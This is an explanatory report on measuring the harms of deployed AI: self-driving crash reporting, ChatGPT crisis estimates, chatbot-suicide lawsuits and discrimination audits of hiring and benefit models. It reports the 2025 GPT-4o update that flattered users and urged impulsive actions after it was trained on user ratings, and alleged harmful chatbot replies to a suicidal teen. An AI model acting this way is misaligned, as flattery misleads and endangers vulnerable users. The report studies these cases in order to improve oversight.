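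Under the new rules, companies no longer have to report Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow, or some minor crashes of self-driving cars. A fall in reports after June 2025 might therefore reflect the rule change rather than safer driving.

### What crash reports leave out

A company can report a crash on time and still leave out the most important fact. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the October 2023 crash did not mention that its car had dragged the woman after hitting her, and the company agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. A count of crashes would have been correct but would not have revealed the hazard, which was that the car pulled over with a person beneath it. The case also weakens the argument that direct contact with regulators makes fast written reports less necessary, because according to California, Cruise did not disclose the dragging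 in person either.

The public often sees less than NHTSA does because companies may ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, argued in comments to NHTSA that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same difficulty with records of three fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reportedly in use. Without the written accounts, outside researchers can count such crashes but have little chance of finding a common cause.

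Sometimes the company itself does not know about a crash. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post, two weeks after the crash. It learned of another in Philadelphia a month after it happened, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the process to transmit information about crashes. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to look for crashes if they have the technical means.

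A company that collects more crash data can look more dangerous. For example, two carmakers' fleets might each drive 100 million miles with driver assistance and have 50 reportable crashes. If one carmaker receives automatic crash alerts and reports 48 crashes, while the other relies on customers to tell it about crashes and reports 15, the first carmaker's crash rate will appear more than three times as high. Adjusting for miles driven would not correct this, because the error is in the crash counts.

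A cluster of similar crashes can be informative even when the crash rate is unknown. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai and its driver-assistance software, openpilot. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that all five crashes were collisions with stopped vehicles. This pattern helps the agency decide what to test much more than five crashes in different situations would have.

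Self-driving cars can also create hazards without crashing. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said that companies had to address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may delay a patient's treatment. Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses, which led to its recall and NHTSA's current inquiry. A car can do this many times before it hits a child. Regulators need complaints, camera footage or the company's driving records to discover such behavior.

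### Crash rates per mile

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, so its crash totals cannot be turned into rates. Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 (82%) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That works out to about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo's cars, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo also reports reductions of 93% in injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% in those involving cyclists.

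Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 55 crashes. That implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, chance alone leaves the true reduction uncertain, from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure were exactly right. The evidence on deaths alone is even weaker, because human drivers would have been involved in only a handful of fatal crashes over that distance.

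The human figure is an estimate, and Waymo has an interest in how it is made. The comparison covers surface streets, so it does not show how the cars perform on freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, but also that the research passed peer review and included work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Human drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, while Waymo must report many of its own, so directly comparing police records with company reports would make Waymo look worse than it is. Even if human drivers had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo assumes, its cars would still have about 64% fewer, rather than 82% fewer.

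A regulator that knows the mileage can also check whether a software update has made the cars more dangerous. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or nearly 17 million a month. At its average crash rate, that would mean about 11 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 23, which would rarely happen by chance, so the problem could show up within weeks. Crashes with serious injuries occur only about once every five months at this mileage, so a doubling of their rate might go unnoticed for years.

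A car with an excellent average safety record can still have a specific defect. Waymo's cars, for example, can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still pass stopped school buses illegally, because such encounters are a tiny part of their driving. To evaluate the fix, NHTSA needs the rate of violations per encounter. If the cars passed 20 buses illegally in 40,000 encounters before the fix and 30 in 120,000 afterwards, the number of violations would have risen by half but the rate would have fallen by half, so the fix would have helped without solving the problem.

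Manufacturers of diagnostic software could publish a denominator too, such as the number of scans their product has read. But its failures would be harder to count than car crashes, because a missed tumor may not be discovered until a year later, if ever. A hospital could look for missed tumors without relying on reports by having radiologists reread a random sample of the scans that the software had marked as normal. If they reread 2,000 such scans and found 10 with a missed tumor, the hospital could estimate that the software misses a tumor in about 0.5% of the scans it marks as normal.

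## Chatbot harms in conversation records

Usually only the user and the provider have a copy of a chatbot conversation, so most of what outsiders know about harms from these conversations comes from companies' own reports and from lawsuits. A chatbot that spends months encouraging someone's delusions leaves only text, whereas police and reporters can examine the wreck after a car crash, and a hospital can have its own radiologists reread a sample of scans.

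### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

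OpenAI trains its models by rating their answers and making highly rated answers more likely. The update added ratings from users, who can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The user ratings and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main rating signal, which had limited flattery.

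In OpenAI's checks, the update generally scored well on standard sets of test questions, including those about behavior. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance. Staff who tried the model didn't name sycophancy as a problem, but some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. A small number of users received the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between its testers' unease and the favorable numbers, and it released the update.

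The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

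The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so a larger test would probably not have helped. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, and OpenAI said it was adding one. It also promised to block future releases over personality or honesty problems, even if the only evidence was its testers' impressions. OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

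### Estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The first two columns of figures in the table come from that report. The last column applies the same rates to the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), which included no new rates.

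| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, and the figures cover only a single week. Over a year, the share of people showing signs of suicidal intent could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they were the same people every week, to almost 8%, if they were different people each week.

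To produce such figures, a company must first define what it is counting. OpenAI writes detailed guides describing the signs of each problem and how the model should and shouldn't respond, and has clinicians review its definitions. Software then flags conversations that seem to match. The count depends heavily on the confidence threshold. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege in their lawsuit against OpenAI that its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the complaint as stating that 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and only 23 above 90%.

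Small errors can greatly distort the reported rate when the true rate is low. Suppose 500 in every million users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week, a rate of 0.05%. The software catches 400 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. The company would report a rate of 0.14%, nearly three times the true one. If an improved version wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the others, the reported rate would fall to 0.09%, although nothing about the users had changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, and warns that later estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones. A regulator could correct for these errors only if it knew how often the software made them.

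OpenAI also reported that, in ordinary use, an update to GPT-5 produced about 65% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and 80% fewer in those about emotional reliance. It did not publish the underlying rates. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the first would leave ten times as many poor replies.

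Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of their ratings. Two clinicians who each randomly labeled half of the replies undesirable would agree 50% of the time, so clinicians can still disagree considerably about what a good reply is.

Software that judges messages one at a time can also miss a danger that develops slowly. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries" intended to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. The summaries initially focus on self-harm and harm to others.

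### Distress and its causes

None of these rates shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour, and the rate could rise because more people with depression started using ChatGPT. But even a low rate could include many people harmed by the chatbot. If ChatGPT had caused or worsened a tenth of the 1.35 million cases of possible suicidal intent, that would be 135,000 people in a single week.

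An A/B test could help answer this question if a company measured distress as well as satisfaction. Suppose 0.15% of users of the old version show signs of suicidal intent, and the company wants to detect a rise to 0.18% with the new one. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, it would need about 290,000 people in each group, or roughly 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Very few academic trials could recruit that many, but a large provider could include them in an ordinary release.

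The results of such a test could still be misleading, because a warmer chatbot might lead people to reveal suicidal thoughts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. That would raise the measured rate without making anyone worse off. The company could then survey both groups, using questions that didn't depend on what people had told the chatbot.

### Studies of chatbot use and wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger controlled studies of ChatGPT. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use it in different ways for four weeks. Some typed, while others spoke with a version that had a neutral or expressive voice. Some discussed personal topics, some discussed impersonal ones, and the rest chose their own.

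In one study, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and spend less time with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, however, so lonely people may have used it more. The features they did assign had mixed effects. The voice versions seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence at first, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the study cannot show how they would have fared without it.

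A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), used software to analyze more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) altered how strongly models sought a relationship with the user and tested them in randomized trials with about 3,500 people. Participants found moderately relationship-seeking models the most appealing and became most attached to them. A month of extensive use did not detectably improve participants' psychological and social health, even though they showed signs of wanting to continue. Like the GPT-4o update, these trials suggest that users' enthusiasm is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for them.

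Chatbots can also help people with mental health problems. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Participants given Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Researchers supervised the conversations and could step in, so the result does not show that people in crisis are safe with a general-purpose chatbot.

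These studies are much too small to measure outcomes as rare as suicide attempts, and they provide little evidence about minors, who feature in many of the lawsuits. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had used AI companions. About a fifth of those users spent at least as much time with the AI as with friends.

### Transcripts in court

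Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, that the chatbot encouraged their son and answered his questions about suicide, and that the company's software had detected the danger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm.

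The family later added that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before the death, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME. According to the complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Weakened ChatGPT's Self-Harm Guardrails in Lead-Up to Teen's Death, Lawsuit Says*, Adam's use rose after one rule change from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. This timing is consistent with the claim that the change made him worse, but he could also have become more desperate for other reasons and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. OpenAI could look for a similar increase among other users after the same change, which would be much better evidence than one person's history.

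OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that the full chat history shows ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also blames misuse, arguing that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*.

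Both sides rely on the same conversations, and much of what each says about them could be true. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. A chatbot could urge someone to call a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, according to the Daily Journal. The transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote and when, but not what Adam would have done without it.

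For several months, the public could read only excerpts of the chats. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted them selectively, and that it had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal to limit the release of sensitive material. By December, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Courts can also order a company to give one person's conversations to another. In April 2026, a woman who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her won an order for his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

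An earlier lawsuit ended before a trial could determine whether a chatbot had caused a teenager's suicide. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In 2025 the judge let the main claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. The court then dismissed her lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

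In February 2026, a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The proceeding was still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, and it could last for years.

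States have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, after Florida filed one in June. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar lawsuit. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about its products' safety. To prove this, they have to show what the company told the public and what its products did, which may be easier than proving what caused a particular death.

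Like the number of entries in an incident database, the number of lawsuits does not measure how often chatbots cause harm. It also depends on whether families find the chats and a lawyer willing to take the case. But the lawsuits have made public some internal details that companies would otherwise be unlikely to release, such as the confidence scores for Adam's messages.

### Analysis without reading conversations

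Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use its chatbot Claude without having staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Clio converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. A language model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio hides groups with too few users or conversations, and an automated check looks for any remaining private information. An analyst might see a group called "coping with a breakup" and its size, but not what anyone wrote.

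The advantage over OpenAI's method is that nobody has to define a harm in advance. If thousands of people started asking a chatbot to speak as their dead parents, a group of those conversations could appear even if no one at the company had thought of that use.

Hiding small groups protects privacy, but it can hide rare harms. If an analyst runs a tool like Clio on a million conversations and hides every group with fewer than 100 users, a dangerous pattern involving 60 people would not appear. On a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, the same pattern could occur in 6,000 of them. Summaries can also omit important details, for example by describing a disguised question about self-harm as help with a short story.

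In 2025 Anthropic used Clio to analyze about 4.5 million conversations. People sought emotional support, personal advice or companionship in 2.9% of them, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all the conversations. Anthropic counted conversations by purpose, while OpenAI counted users who showed signs of a crisis, so the figures can't be used to tell which chatbot has more vulnerable users. Anthropic also analyzed each conversation separately, so it could not detect growing dependence.

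### Outside checks and privacy

A regulator could start by asking companies for totals. Stein and colleagues suggest requesting the number of users and how often people use a system for purposes such as therapy. They point to a British law that already lets the national statistics office require data from businesses. These totals would provide denominators for calculating rates of harm, but they would not show whether a company's software classified conversations correctly.

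A regulator could test the software on invented conversations with known correct labels. This would protect users' privacy, but people in real distress may express themselves less clearly than invented ones. Independent clinicians could instead review real conversations at a secure site. Reading those of 500 flagged users would give a good estimate of how many the software had flagged wrongly. Finding the cases it had missed would be much harder. If one in 5,000 unflagged users had shown signs of suicidal intent, the clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 50,000 unflagged users to find ten such cases.

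Letting officials read chatbot conversations would be a serious intrusion. People tell chatbots things they have not told their families, and Stein and colleagues note that users expect these conversations to remain private. Some might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts if they knew an official could read their messages. They could then miss out on help, and the measured rate of suicidal thoughts would fall even though just as many people had them.

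Users could instead volunteer their conversations for research, which Stein and colleagues also suggest. But someone who hides a chatbot relationship from a spouse is unlikely to volunteer, so the sample could miss the people at greatest risk. When people run an openly available model on their own computers, no company has a record of what they say to it.

Companies already scan conversations for signs of danger, so giving a regulator the totals would add little intrusion. Wrong flags can do more harm when a company acts on them. The software from the earlier example would wrongly flag 900,000 people every week if it made errors about 0.1% of 900 million users. Those errors would distort an estimated percentage, but if the company also alerted someone else, each one could reveal a private conversation or frighten a family. ChatGPT already sends some safety alerts to parents, and in February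 2026 OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults, who can choose a trusted contact.

The lawsuits may also discourage companies from monitoring conversations closely. The Raines cite OpenAI's flags as evidence that it detected the danger their son was in. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that monitored conversations more thoroughly would have a harder time arguing this.

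Protecting children can also conflict with protecting privacy. The eight states accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. To find out, the company might have to collect more data about everyone, including adults who would rather not prove their age.

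## Discrimination against subgroups in decision records and audits

Someone who loses a job or a benefit because of an algorithm rarely has evidence as revealing as a chatbot transcript. A single rejection letter cannot show a pattern of discrimination, so investigators have to compare decisions about many people. They can analyze an organization's real decisions, send it applications from invented people who differ in one trait, or pool the complaints it receives.

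### A health score that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers have used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the score's effects at a large teaching hospital, using records on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra care and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

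The score did not use race, and it predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The score correctly predicted this lower spending, but the hospital treated it as lower need.

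To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to make the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the threshold fell by 84%.

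This is strong evidence because the hospital had recorded race, scores and later health for the same people. The health records may have been incomplete, though, and if doctors had missed more illnesses in Black patients, the true gap was even larger. The developer could have found the fault before release by comparing the scores with illness as well as cost.

### Benefit checks in the Netherlands

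The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks. One of its risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay years of benefits over small paperwork mistakes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

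The model was only one cause of the harm. Officials also applied a harsh repayment rule, which the courts upheld for years. Decision records can reveal the harm done by the whole process, but investigators need to know who was selected for checks, and why, to work out the model's part.

The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either.

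Amsterdam's Smart Check model selected welfare applications for investigation using 15 pieces of data, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants, so the developers reweighted the cases in its training data. The city tried the revised model on real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on its live results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. They reported in 2025 that the bias had reversed in the pilot, and the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

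The city's own evaluation was less definite. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, Smart Check seemed to produce fewer false positives than the old method, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. These findings are compatible, because a model can make fewer mistakes overall and still distribute them unfairly. A short pilot may also include too few people to distinguish bias from chance. Suppose it includes 300 women and 300 men with valid applications, and the model wrongly flags 16% of the women and 12% of the men. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 percentage points, so the model might still wrongly flag both groups at the same underlying rate.

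Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred." Her claim is too strong for a case like the American health score, where old records contained the fault, but it fits Smart Check better, since the developers had tested for bias and corrected what they found.

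### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.2 million applications that one company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It then recommended applicants whose results resembled the employees' results. The researchers believe employers were very likely to reject the other applicants.

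US regulators use the "four-fifths rule" to flag possible discrimination in hiring. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so it passed.

The result changed when the researchers tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% failed the rule, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these received 14.7% of applications. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group for each of these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would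 have gone forward.

Bana, one of the researchers, explains in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) how an average can hide discrimination. A model might favor a group for warehouse jobs and disfavor it for finance jobs, so the two biases cancel out in the average. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance appears to let auditors merge data from many employers, which would hide this pattern.

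The software also rejected some people everywhere they applied. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Each of the 939 applicants would still have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models in the simulation.

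Repeated rejection is not necessarily unfair, since some people may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for. Bommasani and colleagues showed that selection rates differed by race, but they had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell whether the games predicted performance well enough to justify the difference.

### Calibrated scores and equal error rates

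Even with complete records, investigators can disagree about whether a system discriminates, as they did over the COMPAS reoffending score. Suppose an agency's model marks benefit claims as high-risk or low-risk. In both group A and group B, 60% of high-risk claims and 20% of low-risk claims contain mistakes, so the scores are equally calibrated. But mistakes are more common overall in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
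|---|---|---|
| Claims with mistakes | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| High-risk claims with mistakes | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Low-risk claims with mistakes | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Correct claims marked high-risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Claims with mistakes marked low-risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

An honest claimant in group A is about four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B, although a high-risk label means the same thing in both groups. The reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that

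FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of claims with mistakes, and PPV is the share of high-risk claims that really contain mistakes. FPR is the share of correct claims marked high-risk, and FNR is the share of claims with mistakes marked low-risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR unless the predictions are perfect or the model catches no mistakes. A better model can narrow the gap in error rates between the groups but will rarely close it.

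The agency could equalize the false positive rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then people with the same score would be treated differently. In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores for different races. People who value equal treatment of innocent claimants will care most about false positives, while an official interpreting a score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone.

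How the agency found the mistakes also matters. If it had checked group A more thoroughly for years, its records would contain more of that group's mistakes even if both groups made the same number. A model trained on those records could look well calibrated while repeating the agency's old suspicion of group A. The health score had a similar problem, since it was calibrated for cost but not for illness.

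### Matched applicants and adverts

An auditor can test whether an applicant's name affects a decision by sending pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. Because the auditor controls the qualifications, differences in ability cannot explain a difference in outcomes, as they could in an analysis of real decisions. Small subgroups, such as older disabled women, are also less of a problem, because the auditor can invent as many applicants as the test needs.

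In one of the largest such studies, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names. Reliably detecting a gap that small takes about 7,200 applications of each kind, by the usual formula for comparing two groups. Some companies discriminated much more than others. Kline and colleagues estimated that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of jobs.

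The 7% figure is an estimate of how often a name changed the employer's response. It is not comparable with the 10.6% of pymetrics positions that failed the four-fifths rule, which is a count of positions with unequal selection rates, whatever the cause. The study also does not isolate the effect of AI, because the employers used a mixture of human and automated screening.

Researchers can test a model on its own. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put different names on more than 500 résumés and had three language models match them with job descriptions. The models favored white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. They never preferred names associated with Black men to those associated with white men. The study shows that names can affect the models' rankings, but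 it did not measure how many employers use these models or whether recruiters follow the rankings.

Audit results for one use of a model may not apply to another. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that audits for unequal impact were designed for systems with a single task, such as scoring loan applications, and suit general-purpose models poorly. An employer that uses such a model to rank résumés would therefore have to repeat the audit with its own instructions and kinds of jobs.

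Auditors can also test who sees job adverts. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) placed adverts on Facebook, targeting the same audience each time. Facebook's software chose who in that audience saw each advert. The people who saw the adverts for lumber jobs were 90% male, while those who saw the adverts for supermarket cashiers were 85% female. But the difference may have arisen because more women clicked on the cashier adverts, or because other advertisers outbid the researchers for women's attention.

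Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) reduced this ambiguity in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They compared adverts for jobs that required similar qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women, such as delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. The audiences Facebook showed the adverts to differed in the same way, but the researchers found no such pattern on LinkedIn. Qualifications are therefore an unlikely explanation for Facebook's results, though users' interests could still have contributed.

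Matched tests work only if the auditor can signal the trait and imitate an applicant. A name on a résumé may suggest social class as well as race. The pymetrics games contained no names, and an auditor could not easily play them "as a Black applicant." Fake applications also waste recruiters' time and involve deception, so a regulator may prefer an organization's real records if it can get them.

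### Pooled complaints

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that many organizations resolve complaints one at a time without looking for patterns. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing, as complaints arrive, whether any group submits more of them than its share of the population would suggest. The population is everyone the system made decisions about, such as all benefit claimants.

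The earlier benefits example shows why this could work. Widows with a foreign pension made up 0.5% of claimants but 7.5% of the people the model wrongly rejected (150 of 2,000). If everyone wrongly rejected were equally likely to complain, and nobody else complained, these widows would submit 7.5% of the complaints, 15 times their share of claimants. Their error rate of 30% is also 15 times the overall rate of 2%.

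In reality, some groups complain more readily than others. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an upper limit, b, on how many complaints a group submits per actual case of harm, relative to the average for everyone. If β is the factor by which the group is overrepresented, then

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the overall rate. If the agency believes that no group complains more than three times as readily as average, a β of 15 means the widows' rate of harm is at least five times the overall rate.

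The agency cannot determine b from the complaints alone, so it has to justify its choice with other evidence, such as a survey. The method also assumes that the agency knows each group's share of the population and records the relevant traits in every complaint. It cannot detect a group whose members do not complain. Widows, for example, may well not complain if they don't know that software rejected them or if they speak little of the agency's language.

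Dai and colleagues tested the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They defined 29 groups by age and sex. With the reports in their original order and an overrepresentation threshold of two, their preferred test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. Later research confirmed that young men faced a higher risk. But Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis, and the reports had no data on race.

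They also simulated complaints about real mortgage denials in 2019 at three large US lenders, using 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, the same test needed an average of 638 complaints to flag a group at a threshold of 1.2. On average, the first group it flagged had 1.7 times the overall risk of being denied a loan despite healthy finances. At a threshold of 1.8, the test needed more than 16,000 complaints.

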